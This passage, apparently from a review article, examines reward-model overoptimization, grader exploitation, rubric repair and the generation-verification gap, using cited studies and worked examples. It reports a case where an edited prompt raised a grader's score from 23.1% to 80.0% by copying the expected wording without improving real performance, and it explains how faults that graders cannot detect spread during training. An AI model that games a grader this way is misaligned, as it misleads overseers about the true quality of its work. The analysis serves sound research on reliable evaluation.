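They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted curve. This 500-fold increase only doubles log M, so the rule would allow about twice the KL divergence and a gain about 40% larger. For the smallest reward model, a simpler curve based on log M fitted about equally well.

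Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and reweighting existing answers, but didn't train the language model itself. Their rule also concerns reward models trained on comparisons. Many of the vision-language graders in use had no such training for their task, so a developer has no obvious value of M for the formula.

The rise and fall isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that found other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Sometimes quality doesn't change. In one case the 2026 paper describes, an edited prompt raised a score for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

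What training converges to depends on the grader, so some researchers try to correct the grader instead of stopping training early. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the generator never trains on the same rubric twice. This should make any single criterion harder to exploit.

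### Whether a model can surpass its grader

In the example with the truth at 1, the model's error after two rounds was 0.025, while the grader's centre was off by 0.3. A model can therefore be more accurate than its grader for a while, but keeping that advantage depends on someone knowing when to stop training.

A more lasting advantage is possible when judging answers is easier than producing them. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and a grader accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the grader accepts 36 correct and 18 wrong, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are correct. A model that learned to match the accepted answers would improve from 40% to 67% correct, even if the grader couldn't answer any of the questions itself. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference the generation–verification gap.

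One study had models grade their own answers and measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers together. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen2 model solved 8.8%, but 25.8% of the solutions it accepted were correct. The three smaller models had almost no gap, although checking a sudoku is much simpler than solving one. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model size. To check an answer about who won a battle, a model needs to know the same fact that it needs to answer the question. Current models could probably check many things that these older ones couldn't, but the problem with trivia doesn't depend on model size.

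If the acceptance rates of 90% and 30% stayed the same, further rounds would raise accuracy from 67% to 86% and then 95%. In practice the rates change, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones the grader is worst at rejecting. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The models also lost variety. They became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many.

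The same thing happens when the grader is a separate model. Song and colleagues found that a given grader helped less as the generator became more capable, since a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. Using a more capable grader increased the benefit again.

The advantage disappears when the grader can't detect the error. If it accepts 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, still only 40% of the accepted answers are correct. For example, a grader that judges web pages from screenshots can't detect that a button does nothing. If the faulty version also looks slightly better, the grader will accept it more often, and training will make the fault more common.

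To keep improving, the generator needs a grader with information the generator lacks, such as test results, a view of the page in use or more real examples. In the digit experiment by Yi and colleagues, for example, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved the digits when the generator, like the grader, started with all 60,000 real images.
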